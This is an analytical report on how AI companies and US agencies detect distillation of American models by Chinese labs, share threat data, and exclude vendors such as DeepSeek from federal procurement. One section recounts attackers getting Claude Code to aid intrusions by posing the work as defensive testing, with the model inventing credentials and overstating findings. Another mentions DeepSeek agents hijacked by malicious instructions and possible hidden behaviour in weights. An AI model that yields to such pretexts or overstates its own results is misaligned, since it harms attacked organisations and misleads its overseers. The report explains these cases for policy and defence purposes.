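An AI provider can log who opened an account, how they pay, the network address and time of each request, and the questions and answers. Software screens these records first. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company uses programs to look for known distillation patterns and for accounts that act together. One request asking Claude to play an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of near-copies from hundreds of linked accounts may suggest distillation.

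Analysts then try to work out who is behind the accounts. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised bursts, and that metadata from the requests led to particular researchers at the lab. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught a third company, MiniMax, while it was still collecting answers, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic says it could follow the operation through to the launch of the finished model, which suggests that it watched for a while, much as a counterintelligence service might.

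Next, the company passes on "technical indicators", such as network addresses, domains and timing patterns. Anthropic says it shares them with other AI companies, cloud providers and "relevant authorities", which it does not name. Companies can reach each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began using the forum in April 2026 to exchange data on attempts to copy their models, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

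AI companies share information with the government through several channels. Many developers have a voluntary channel with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, has published a voluntary procedure for reporting AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities, including what it does with the reports (CISA, 2025). Google's briefings to the Pentagon are a third channel.

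Government analysts can compare a company's indicators with reports from its rivals and with secret sources. For example, a company may see that forty accounts share a payment card, and an agency that intercepts foreign communications might learn who ordered the accounts opened and on whose behalf. How often that happens is not public.

### Why one company may see very little

Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. It did not give the period, but each account would have averaged about 22 exchanges a day over one month or fewer than four a day over six months, and many programmers send more than either number in a morning.

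The average also doesn't show how widely the companies differed. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so each account must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges. The other two companies' accounts would then have averaged about 570 each, which makes them harder to notice.

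Suppose a laboratory sends 1.2 million requests in a month, split equally among three model companies and, at each company, between direct access and a cloud platform. This produces six sets of logs with 200,000 requests each. If each set contains 1,000 accounts, each account averages 200 requests a month, or about seven a day. Suppose also that each payment card pays for twelve accounts, two in each set. Any one firm sees pairs of accounts on the same card, which might belong to married couples. Someone with all six sets would see 6,000 accounts on 500 cards, used to ask the same kinds of questions.

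Anthropic describes a real campaign in which a reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Pooling records would show investigators more of such a network, but also the activity of more innocent people.

### The advisory of September 8, 2026

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 the six have extracted billions of tokens (word fragments that models read and write) in millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers and spread their requests over many accounts and platforms. The agencies consider distillation the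 core of the six companies' development strategy.

The agencies ask American AI companies to do three things immediately:

1. Detect suspicious requests, accounts, networks and behaviour, and limit the damage.
2. Subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
3. Share intelligence across model companies, cloud platforms and resellers, so that scattered activity becomes visible as one campaign.

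In the advisory, the agencies also judge that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". US intelligence agencies normally use "likely" for a probability of about 55 to 80%. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction and offer government awareness as an inference.

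The Chinese government almost certainly knew of the accusation by September. By May, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) had cited a State Department cable that mentioned a formal protest to Beijing. In July, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. But awareness of the accusation does not establish whether the government knew of particular campaigns in 2024 or asked for them, which is a much more important question for counterintelligence.

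Parts of the advisory are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a list of American models to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January. Later versions of R1 and V3 may explain some of this, but they can't explain how a campaign that ended in mid-2025 used a model released in September. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and run for free. None of this shows that the main accusation is false, but it suggests that someone compiled the lists carelessly.

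Officials should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Anthropic reported in February that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. SecureWorld's account of the advisory includes the same 24-hour switch. If the agencies got that detail from Anthropic, their advisory doesn't independently confirm it, though a procurement officer who reads both may think it does.

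### How a warning becomes a detection rule

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* summarises the warning signs that the agencies gave companies. A security team has to turn each sign into a rule that software can apply, choose a threshold, and decide what happens to an account that crosses it. The rules and innocent explanations below are illustrations.

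| Warning sign | Possible rule | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Use around the clock with no idle periods | Flag accounts with no quiet hours for several days | An AI agent working overnight |
| New subscription that quickly reaches its limit | Flag accounts that hit the limit on their first day | Someone who subscribed for one large job |
| Usage out of proportion to the subscription | Compare each account with others on the same plan | An unusually heavy user |
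| Coordinated behaviour across accounts | Link accounts by payment details and timing | A class or an office using the same tool |
| Sudden change in identifying data | Flag abrupt changes of country or device | A traveller |

Round-the-clock use is becoming a less reliable sign of distillation. It used to be a fair clue that no person was typing, but companies now sell agents for that kind of work. A rule that combines several signs would produce fewer false alarms but miss more of the careful distillers.

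The agencies suggest that providers give a suspected account less detailed reasoning, a different but correct route to the answer, or responses in an inconsistent style. The provider can also move the account to a weaker model without telling its owner, since a warning would help a distiller adapt. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes. But SecureWorld notes that a heavy user running a benchmark can look very much like a distiller, and the provider may not know which it is dealing with. An agency that buys a model through an ordinary commercial account should therefore ask whether the provider could move it to a weaker model without notice.

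Uren doubts that exchanging warnings will achieve much. In April the White House promised to share information about distillation, help companies coordinate, develop best practices and consider ways to hold those responsible to account. He thinks these steps are reasonable but compares them to the ineffective measures the government used during two decades of Chinese intellectual-property theft. He would prefer tighter limits on chip exports. He is probably right that warnings won't stop a determined laboratory, but they could make copying slower and more expensive. The agencies have published no figures that would show whether they do.

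### The dispute over distillation

China's Commerce Ministry replied the day after the advisory. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusation baseless and said distillation is a neutral technique that model companies use worldwide, including American ones. The ministry also accused Washington of using security agencies to help private companies in a commercial dispute. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reports the ministry's claim that some American firms have disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models. The ministry had made a similar claim in July, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not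 immediately respond to requests for comment, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

The charge of a double standard has some merit. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies also face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over their training data. The companies supplying the evidence also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its February report to argue for export controls that would hold those competitors back.

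The agencies concede that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to the scale, the disguised access and the breach of the providers' terms. Anthropic, which distils its own models into smaller ones, makes the same distinction. It adds that a copied model may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and that anyone can use the copy if its maker releases it openly. This risk is a reason to care about distillation, but it doesn't help establish who did it.

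There is strong evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers, and much of it comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other Chinese documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material. But these researchers published their methods under their own names, so their papers can't prove that developers ran covert campaigns using false accounts.

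Outsiders depend on the agencies and the American companies for those. Anthropic said it was publishing its findings "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only totals, descriptions and one approximate example of a prompt, which an outsider can't use to trace an account to a laboratory. Companies have a reason to withhold addresses and account records, because publishing them would show distillers what to change, but they could still let an independent examiner inspect the records in private. Uren notes that OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks in February. Their reports make it less likely that Anthropic misread its own logs, though all three companies have a similar interest in the outcome.

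The argument over Kimi K3 shows how much room remains for disagreement. Moonshot released the model in July 2026, and within days the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build it. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is consistent with the accusation, but also with K3 having been trained on a large number of Claude conversations from the open web. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the claim and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

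It is even less certain how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The agencies infer its central role partly from "sheer scale", but billions of tokens are not many by industry standards. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in the first and largest stage, and ten billion would be less than 0.1% of that. Later stages use far less text, however, and a few thousand good answers can be very useful there, as the Shanghai researchers evidently thought. The totals therefore don't show how much distillation contributed.

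Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but do not instruct companies to distil American models. Chinese developers have recently asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection, which they would be unlikely to ask if they were following secret orders. Large-scale copying probably took place, but the claim that it is the core of Chinese AI is unproven, and the advisory did not allege that the state directed it. Several governments and agencies have restricted DeepSeek's products, largely for other reasons.

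### Company reports on state-backed misuse

Usage records can also expose spies who use a model to attack someone else. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which got into a few of its targets. The attackers got the model to help by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, although it sometimes invented credentials or overstated its findings.

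The company noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it closed accounts, notified organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public in November. Some security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical indicators other defenders would need to check their own networks. Such a report also advertises the product's power. Still, a company has little commercial reason to invent a story in which its safeguards failed, and the admission about invented credentials makes the account more believable.

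Google has a larger intelligence operation, which predates the current models. Sandra Joyce, its vice-president for threat intelligence, told a House subcommittee in June that a suspected Chinese group had used AI agents to probe Asian technology firms, and that a North Korean group, APT45, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse ways of exploiting software flaws (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). Google uses what it learns to adjust its models and the filters around them, so one group's misuse can change what the models refuse for every customer.

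AI companies' reports on misuse are often the first public notice of a state's methods, but each company chooses what to publish and sees mainly its own services. An attacker can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, which leaves the developer with no usage log. If American companies get better at catching spies, some spies will move to such models, and the companies may then report less misuse even though the total hasn't fallen.

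### Gold Eagle

Agencies and companies also need to share information about software flaws, which AI now finds very quickly. Gold Eagle is the US government's AI-powered clearinghouse for these flaws. A clearinghouse's basic job is to collect reports, match up duplicates, decide which flaws are most urgent and get the details to people who can repair them.

In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts say the government's promises for the clearinghouse are overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful to a hospital with three technicians and hundreds of warnings. Someone would still have to write and test each patch, then install it, often on old equipment that its owner is afraid to switch off.

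A central collection of unrepaired flaws would also be an excellent target for a foreign intelligence service, and it could tempt the home government, because agencies that hack foreign networks use the same kinds of flaws. A company deciding whether to contribute would reasonably want to know who can read its reports before a repair is ready, and whether any agency may use the flaws in attacks.

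### What the law allows and what customers know

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) points companies to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with the government for a cybersecurity purpose, and protects companies that follow its rules. Agencies may use what they receive for several purposes besides network defence, including prosecuting espionage and trade-secret theft, so a company's security report can lawfully become counterintelligence material. The Act lapsed on October 1, 2025, and Congress revived it that November for only a few months, so companies should check that it is in force before relying on it.

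The Act does not clearly cover distillation, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that solely violates a consumer term of service or licence. A laboratory that buys ordinary subscriptions and trains on the answers may have done little more than that. A company could argue that false identities and attempts to get around safeguards go beyond a breach of terms, or that a business contract isn't a consumer one. These arguments are reasonable, but a lawyer would want more legal certainty before handing over thousands of customers' records. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, asked for guidance on this subject in testimony printed with Joyce's. According to SecureWorld, the agencies called for more sharing three months later but did not specify who would organise it or what legal protection companies would have.

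Antitrust law matters because the companies pooling information are rivals. The 2015 Act exempts the exchange of threat indicators from antitrust liability, but it does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists, prices or competitive plans. Sharing a list of hostile network addresses is probably safe, but sharing a blacklist of named customers is riskier, especially if it includes a startup that competes with the companies that drew it up. Meserole also wants clearer rules on antitrust, export controls and when information given voluntarily to an agency might become public.

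Privacy law sets other limits. Before sharing under the 2015 Act, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when providers of communication and data-storage services may volunteer customers' messages and records to the government, with exceptions for consent, emergencies and protecting the provider's own rights or property. It is not settled how far this law covers conversations with an AI model. Constitutional limits on searches can also apply if the government gets a company to search on its behalf, since courts may then treat the company as the government's agent. They are less likely to do so when a company investigates fraud for its own reasons than when it works through a list of names from the FBI.

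The 2015 Act gives agencies no power to demand indicators, or to make a contract depend on sharing them. An agency may still obtain records by other means, such as a warrant or subpoena. Because the government is also the companies' customer and regulator, a vendor hoping for another government contract may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary request.

Customers generally learn about this sharing from a privacy policy. These policies commonly reserve the right to give data to the authorities to comply with the law or to prevent fraud and abuse, without listing the agencies or promising to notify the person concerned. The indicators that companies pass on may be mostly technical, but the investigations behind them can involve identifying people and reading their requests. Anthropic traced accounts to individual researchers and examined DeepSeek's questions about dissidents and party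 leaders. Someone who bought cheap access to Claude from certain resellers could have had their requests mixed in with those of a distillation campaign, and would probably never find out who had read them.

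## Screening and excluding a vendor for foreign ties

The September advisory accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, but it did not stop any agency from buying their products. Officials need a separate legal power to do that, and they had already used it against one of the six, DeepSeek, without telling the public before the advisory came out. Most vendors only go through an ordinary screening, in which an official asks who owns the company, which country's laws it must obey, where its data goes, and whose models are inside the product.

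### Owners and investors

The official starts with the company's registration papers, its list of shareholders and any large loans. A company that wants a facility clearance must also report on Standard Form 328 whether foreign persons own 5% or more of its shares and whether it has foreign directors or debts. A vendor selling an unclassified chatbot may never have to complete that form.

The size of an investor's stake is a weak guide to its influence. Suppose a foreign state provides 30% of the money in a venture fund, and the fund owns 20% of an AI startup. The state has a 6% interest in the startup but probably no vote, because investors in such funds usually leave decisions to the managers. Another foreign investor might own only 2% but have a seat on the board. To tell these cases apart, the official needs the shareholder agreements and the names of the fund's investors, which private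 companies and funds rarely publish. Much of the check therefore depends on the vendor's answers, which can go out of date within months if someone buys the company.

Officials also compare names with government lists, which have gaps of their own. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts American exports to listed companies. It does not forbid buying from them, but a listing is a useful warning. In June 2026, MEXC's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that a government committee had approved additions that the department had not published. An official who searched the list for DeepSeek that month would have found nothing and might have been reassured.

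The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, has historically relied on databases and a handful of companies to judge whether a vendor might be risky, according to FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official*. James Wolff, the agency's chief information officer, said a small firm then found an "incredible risk" in a system provider that the other checks had missed. The agency is dropping the provider, but Wolff said that much of the rest of the government and the economy shares the risk.

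Wolff did not publicly identify the vendor or the risk, which may have been unrelated to foreign ownership. Few agencies have more reason to look carefully, yet this one missed the problem until it paid for another opinion. Wolff also complained that companies sometimes tell customers about a breach only after it reaches the news, so an agency that checks a vendor thoroughly before buying may still not learn promptly of a later breach.

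### Law and data

In principle, an official can easily find out which laws a vendor must obey by looking up where the company and its parent are registered and reading the statutes. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. From a statute, the official can learn what a government may demand, but not whether it has ever done so. That hardly matters for a company whose headquarters and engineers are all in China, because it would be rash to assume that the company could refuse.

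The harder cases are companies registered in Singapore whose engineers work in Shenzhen, or American companies with a Chinese subsidiary. The official then needs to know who could carry out a demand from the foreign state. If nobody within that state's reach can open customer data or change the product, the law gives the state little practical power over either. The official may be able to find out who has this access from staff lists and access records, if the vendor will share them, but not from registration papers.

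Engineers can partly test where a product sends data. They install it on an isolated machine, type in invented text and record every address it contacts. South Korea's intelligence service reported in 2025 that DeepSeek collected users' keyboard patterns, which could help identify them, and sent the data to Chinese servers, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices*.

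Such a recording shows only where the data goes first. If a product sends its prompts to a server in Virginia, the test cannot show whether an engineer abroad can log in to that server or whether the vendor copies the logs elsewhere. The official would need a list of the vendor's subcontractors and the right to inspect its access logs, and would have to repeat the test after major updates.

### The model inside the product

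The origin of a product's model is the hardest thing to establish. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee point out in a joint report of November 20 that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

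Purchase records don't help much in identifying companies that use Chinese models, because open weights are usually free. The joint report covers DoorDash, the food-delivery company, whose engineers had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. It also covers Airbnb, which runs adapted Qwen models for customer support on American infrastructure. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

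An official who checks only a vendor's ownership can miss foreign components in its products. SpaceX, an American company, is one of the eight with agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. In August 2026 it bought the maker of Cursor, a programming tool. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor's own model, Composer 2, was developed from Kimi K2.5, a model made by Moonshot in China. The public learned this only after an independent developer discovered it. There is no public sign that Composer 2 runs on classified networks, and Cursor has told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models.

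The committees recommend a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of a product's AI components. Without such records, the official mostly has to trust the seller. An examiner with access to the weights can compare them with those of known models, since light retraining leaves most weights close to their original values. Customers of a hosted service can't do this because they never see the weights. Asking the model who made it seems to be a poor substitute, since Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude. A model distilled from another's answers need not share any weights with it, so even a careful comparison could miss the connection.

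### AI tools that look for foreign links

Agencies have started using AI for some of this work. Wolff said early experiments at the nuclear agency showed that AI adds at least some value to vendor checks and might let the agency spend less on outside services. The Transportation Department uses AI to check people and organisations applying for research grants for links to adversaries, according to *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (Graham, 2026).

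The Pentagon plans to have AI do the first screening of the professors it funds for ties to China, because it has too few people to do the work. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found two overseers responsible for checking 27,000 research awards. If each award took an hour, the two would need more than six years of full-time work.

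Critics told Sternstein that the software can get the timing and nature of a research partnership wrong. Under the Pentagon's rules, writing a paper with a scientist in China is not enough to lose funding, so officials have to assess each researcher's outside money and affiliations rather than rely on a program that finds two names on one paper. David Cattler, who ran the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency until September 2025, considers such tools very useful for finding patterns in large datasets, but wants human analysts to judge context and intent.

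Few public error rates exist for these tools, but a hypothetical example shows the difficulty. Suppose 27 of the 27,000 awards involve a serious hidden tie, and the software catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It would flag about 24 real cases and 539 innocent ones, so only one flag in 23 would be right. The software would still help, because two overseers could properly investigate 563 awards. But if they refused every flagged applicant, they would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong. Some academics fear this outcome because they watched prosecutors charge dozens of scientists of Chinese descent under the first Trump administration's China Initiative and then drop nearly all the charges.

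Research grants are also easier to screen than AI vendors. Professors' papers list their co-authors and employers, but a startup's investors and the base model in its product may not appear in any database. When they don't, the software can't check them, so a clean result is very weak evidence that the vendor has no foreign ties.

### How an exclusion order comes about

If screening turns up a serious problem, one agency can usually just buy something else. To keep a company out of many agencies at once, the government can use the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA. It grew out of a 2017 directive in which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) barred agencies from using antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. The main procedure has six steps:

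1. Someone refers a product or company to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several departments, including Justice, Commerce and War. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) notes that referrals can come from outside the government.
2. The Council reviews public and non-public information and may recommend exclusion, which stops new purchases, or removal of products already in use. It does not publish its recommendations.
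3. The Council notifies the company, which has 30 days to reply unless it gets an extension.
4. The recommendation goes to three officials: the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of War for defence systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. Each can adopt it, change it or turn it down.
5. An official who adopts it issues an order. Agencies can then ask for exceptions.
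6. The company has 60 days after notice of the order to appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

The 30-day reply is the company's main chance to correct a mistake, but the company can't easily rebut evidence it isn't allowed to see. An appeal may not make up for that. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, which rested on a different section of the Act, and treated the department's failure to follow the required notice procedure as harmless error.

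### Acronis, the first order

This process took seven years to produce its first order, which was against Acronis, a Swiss company that sells cybersecurity and data-protection software. In 2025 the Director of National Intelligence excluded the company and its affiliates from intelligence agencies' purchases and ordered the agencies to remove its products. A Mayer Brown article on Mondaq gives the order's active date as July 11, but the government didn't post it on SAM.gov, its contracting website, until September 15.

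The order gave no public reasons. Its SAM.gov entry, which Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* reproduces, refers only to information in the notice sent to Acronis. The secrecy may have protected an intelligence source, but other customers, such as state governments, could not tell whether the problem was the company's owners, a technical flaw, or a concern only for intelligence agencies. Screening by a list of hostile countries would not have flagged Acronis, because it is a Swiss company.

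The order bound only the intelligence agencies and their contractors, but the General Services Administration took Acronis off GSA Advantage, an online store that serves the whole government. A company can therefore lose much more business than a narrow order requires.

### Three orders against DeepSeek

DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the civilian order against DeepSeek on July 24, 2026. ExecutiveGov (2026) takes that date from the Federal Register notice, and MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* gives the same one, but CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the order to June 26. The Federal Register published the notice on October 20, a day after DHS made it available for inspection.

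The order took effect when DHS issued it, and agencies had 60 days, until September 22, to request exceptions. An agency had to explain why it needed the product, for example for a critical mission, and how it would limit the risk. A software company with DeepSeek inside its product could have helped a customer make that case, but the order became public almost a month after the deadline. DHS may have delayed publication so that agencies could check their networks before DeepSeek found out, although under the Act the Council should already have notified the company.

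DHS objected to DeepSeek partly because it stores data in China, where the government has wide powers to obtain it. DHS also objected that the service collects personal details and may "fingerprint" users' devices, and that government staff or contractors could type sensitive information into it. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) adds that DHS warned of possible malware or other weaknesses in the models, citing research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

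The Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders without giving public reasons. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) compares the three orders and finds the civilian one broader, because it also covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek. A tool built on DeepSeek could therefore be banned at the Department of Agriculture but allowed at the War Department, unless another rule prohibited it. One would expect the military to be stricter. Because two of the orders are unexplained, the public cannot tell whether the difference reflects a judgement about risk or just separate drafting.

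### The hosted service and the open weights

DHS's reasons apply much more strongly to DeepSeek's app and website than to its open weights. The app and website send users' questions to DeepSeek, but a company can run the weights in an American data centre without sending DeepSeek its questions.

| Risk DHS named | DeepSeek's app or website | Open weights on an American server |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers reach China | Yes | No, if the operator blocks outside connections |
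| DeepSeek collects account and device details | Yes | No DeepSeek account needed |
| China's government demands users' data from DeepSeek | Possible at any time | DeepSeek has no data to hand over |
| Security flaws in the iPhone app | Yes | App not in use |
| Malware | Possible in the app or an update | Possible in some file formats and in code that comes with the weights |
| Inaccurate, biased or harmful answers | Yes | Yes |

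The first four risks largely disappear when an American company runs the weights itself and controls the network. A faulty phone app is weak evidence for the malware claim, because it shows poor engineering in the app and nothing about the weights. The company can also choose a file format that holds only numbers and check any code that comes with the weights. CyberScoop points out that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too. The case for excluding DeepSeek's own service is still strong, because an agency has no good way to stop DeepSeek or the Chinese state from reading what its staff send.

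The weights pose other risks. The joint House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt touched on politically sensitive subjects. This may be a side effect of training, but it could still introduce a flaw into a government program, wherever the model is hosted. CAISI's tests also found that agents built on DeepSeek were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. A developer could also, in principle, plant hidden behaviour that a buyer might never find.

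These are decent arguments for keeping the weights off sensitive systems, wherever DeepSeek keeps its data. But they also apply to other developers, and the order names only DeepSeek. An agency could comply by switching to Qwen or Kimi and still accept much the same risk from another Chinese company. The order's own reasons don't justify covering every American copy of the weights or restricting only one developer.

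### What "developed using DeepSeek implementations" covers

The civilian order requires agencies to remove third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". This clearly includes a chatbot that sends questions to DeepSeek's servers, and almost certainly a search tool running on adapted DeepSeek weights in an American cloud. DHS probably had products like the search tool in mind.

Other cases are less clear. A company may have trained its own model on DeepSeek's answers, so that it used DeepSeek in development but ships none of DeepSeek's weights. A programmer may have asked DeepSeek to write part of an accounting program, which in ordinary English was also developed using DeepSeek. "Implementation" usually means working code, and DeepSeek has published code that makes other companies' models run faster. Read that way, the phrase could cover American software that uses this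 code to run models, even if it includes no Chinese model.

The sensible reading is that a product counts if it contains DeepSeek's weights or sends data to DeepSeek. That fits the reasons DHS gave, and a company can check for both, while nobody could reliably check whether any programmer at any supplier had ever asked DeepSeek for help. A contractor relying on this narrower reading would still be wise to put it in writing and ask the contracting officer to confirm it.

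The order's ban on new purchases is narrower than its removal requirement. The ban covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and "their products", while the removal requirement also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek, according to the passages the law firm Wiley quotes in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Read literally, the order would let an agency buy such a product and then require the agency to remove it. No sensible buyer would do this, but lawyers could still dispute what the order prohibits.

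### A contractor with 40 software products

The government relies on contractors to find much of the affected software. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), a standard contract clause, sets out their duties. Suppose a company runs a help desk for a civilian agency. It has 40 software products and knows that three of them run on open-weight models. Its contract includes the clause, and the government asked for bids in March 2026, before the DeepSeek order.

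On Monday, October 26, the compliance manager searches SAM.gov for new orders, as she must at least every three months, and finds the one against DeepSeek. She first sets aside ten products that only the company's commercial staff use, because FASCSA orders apply only to a contractor's federal work (Mayer Brown, 2026). The company could still use DeepSeek for private customers. But an article in National Law Review complained after the Acronis order that contractors had to guess what counts as prohibited "use". She isn't sure whether the payroll program for the help-desk staff counts, so she keeps it on her list, which leaves 30 products to check.

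She must now make a "reasonable inquiry". The clause defines this as a search for information the company already has, and no audit is necessary. She goes through purchase records, licences, technical documents and emails, and talks to the engineers. The three products known to run on open-weight models turn out differently:

- **The document search tool.** On Wednesday, October 28, she finds a licence file naming DeepSeek's weights. The model runs on an American server, but the order makes no exception for that. She has three business days, so her report is due on Monday, November 2.
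- **The translation tool.** It runs on Qwen. The order doesn't cover Alibaba, so she has nothing to report.
- **The meeting summariser.** The supplier's brochure mentions only "a leading open-weight model". Since the company has no information about which one, she could probably stop there. She asks the supplier anyway, and on Thursday, November 5, it tells her that the model is DeepSeek's. This starts another three-day clock, which runs out on Tuesday, November 10.

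Each report goes to the contracting officer and lists the contract, the banned source, the supplier, and the product's brand, model number and description, along with any readily available information about reducing the risk. On a War Department contract, she would file through a Pentagon website and check against that department's order. Within ten business days of the first report (by November 17, allowing for Veterans Day), she must explain what the company did to keep DeepSeek out and what more it will do.

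She found nothing about AI in the records of the other 27 products, but they could still use DeepSeek, since a supplier may have added an AI feature in a recent update. The inquiry covers only what the company already knows, so a contractor has less to check if it keeps poor records and more if it questions its suppliers closely. The contractor must also include the clause in its subcontracts, but without the duty to search SAM.gov. A supplier may therefore not know that the order covers the model it uses, and the contractor, which knows about the order, may not know that the supplier uses that model.

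A contractor may have to report a product without having to stop using it. Wiley tells contractors that they may not use DeepSeek on civilian contracts in future, but under the clause, an order issued after the request for bids applies to an existing contract only once the government adds it to that contract. The manager must report the search tool either way. If the contracting officer then adds the order, the company can ask for a waiver or replace the tool. It may have to bear the cost, because the clause does not guarantee extra money or time, though the company can seek both under another part of the contract.

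DoorDash told the House committees that it could replace Chinese models in most of its uses almost immediately, but that replacing a model embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. The DeepSeek order calls for immediate removal unless an agency gets an exception.

### The China FIREWALL Act

Several members of Congress want to exclude AI by country instead of company by company. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670, on October 1, 2026. It went to the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee. According to MeriTalk, it would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them.

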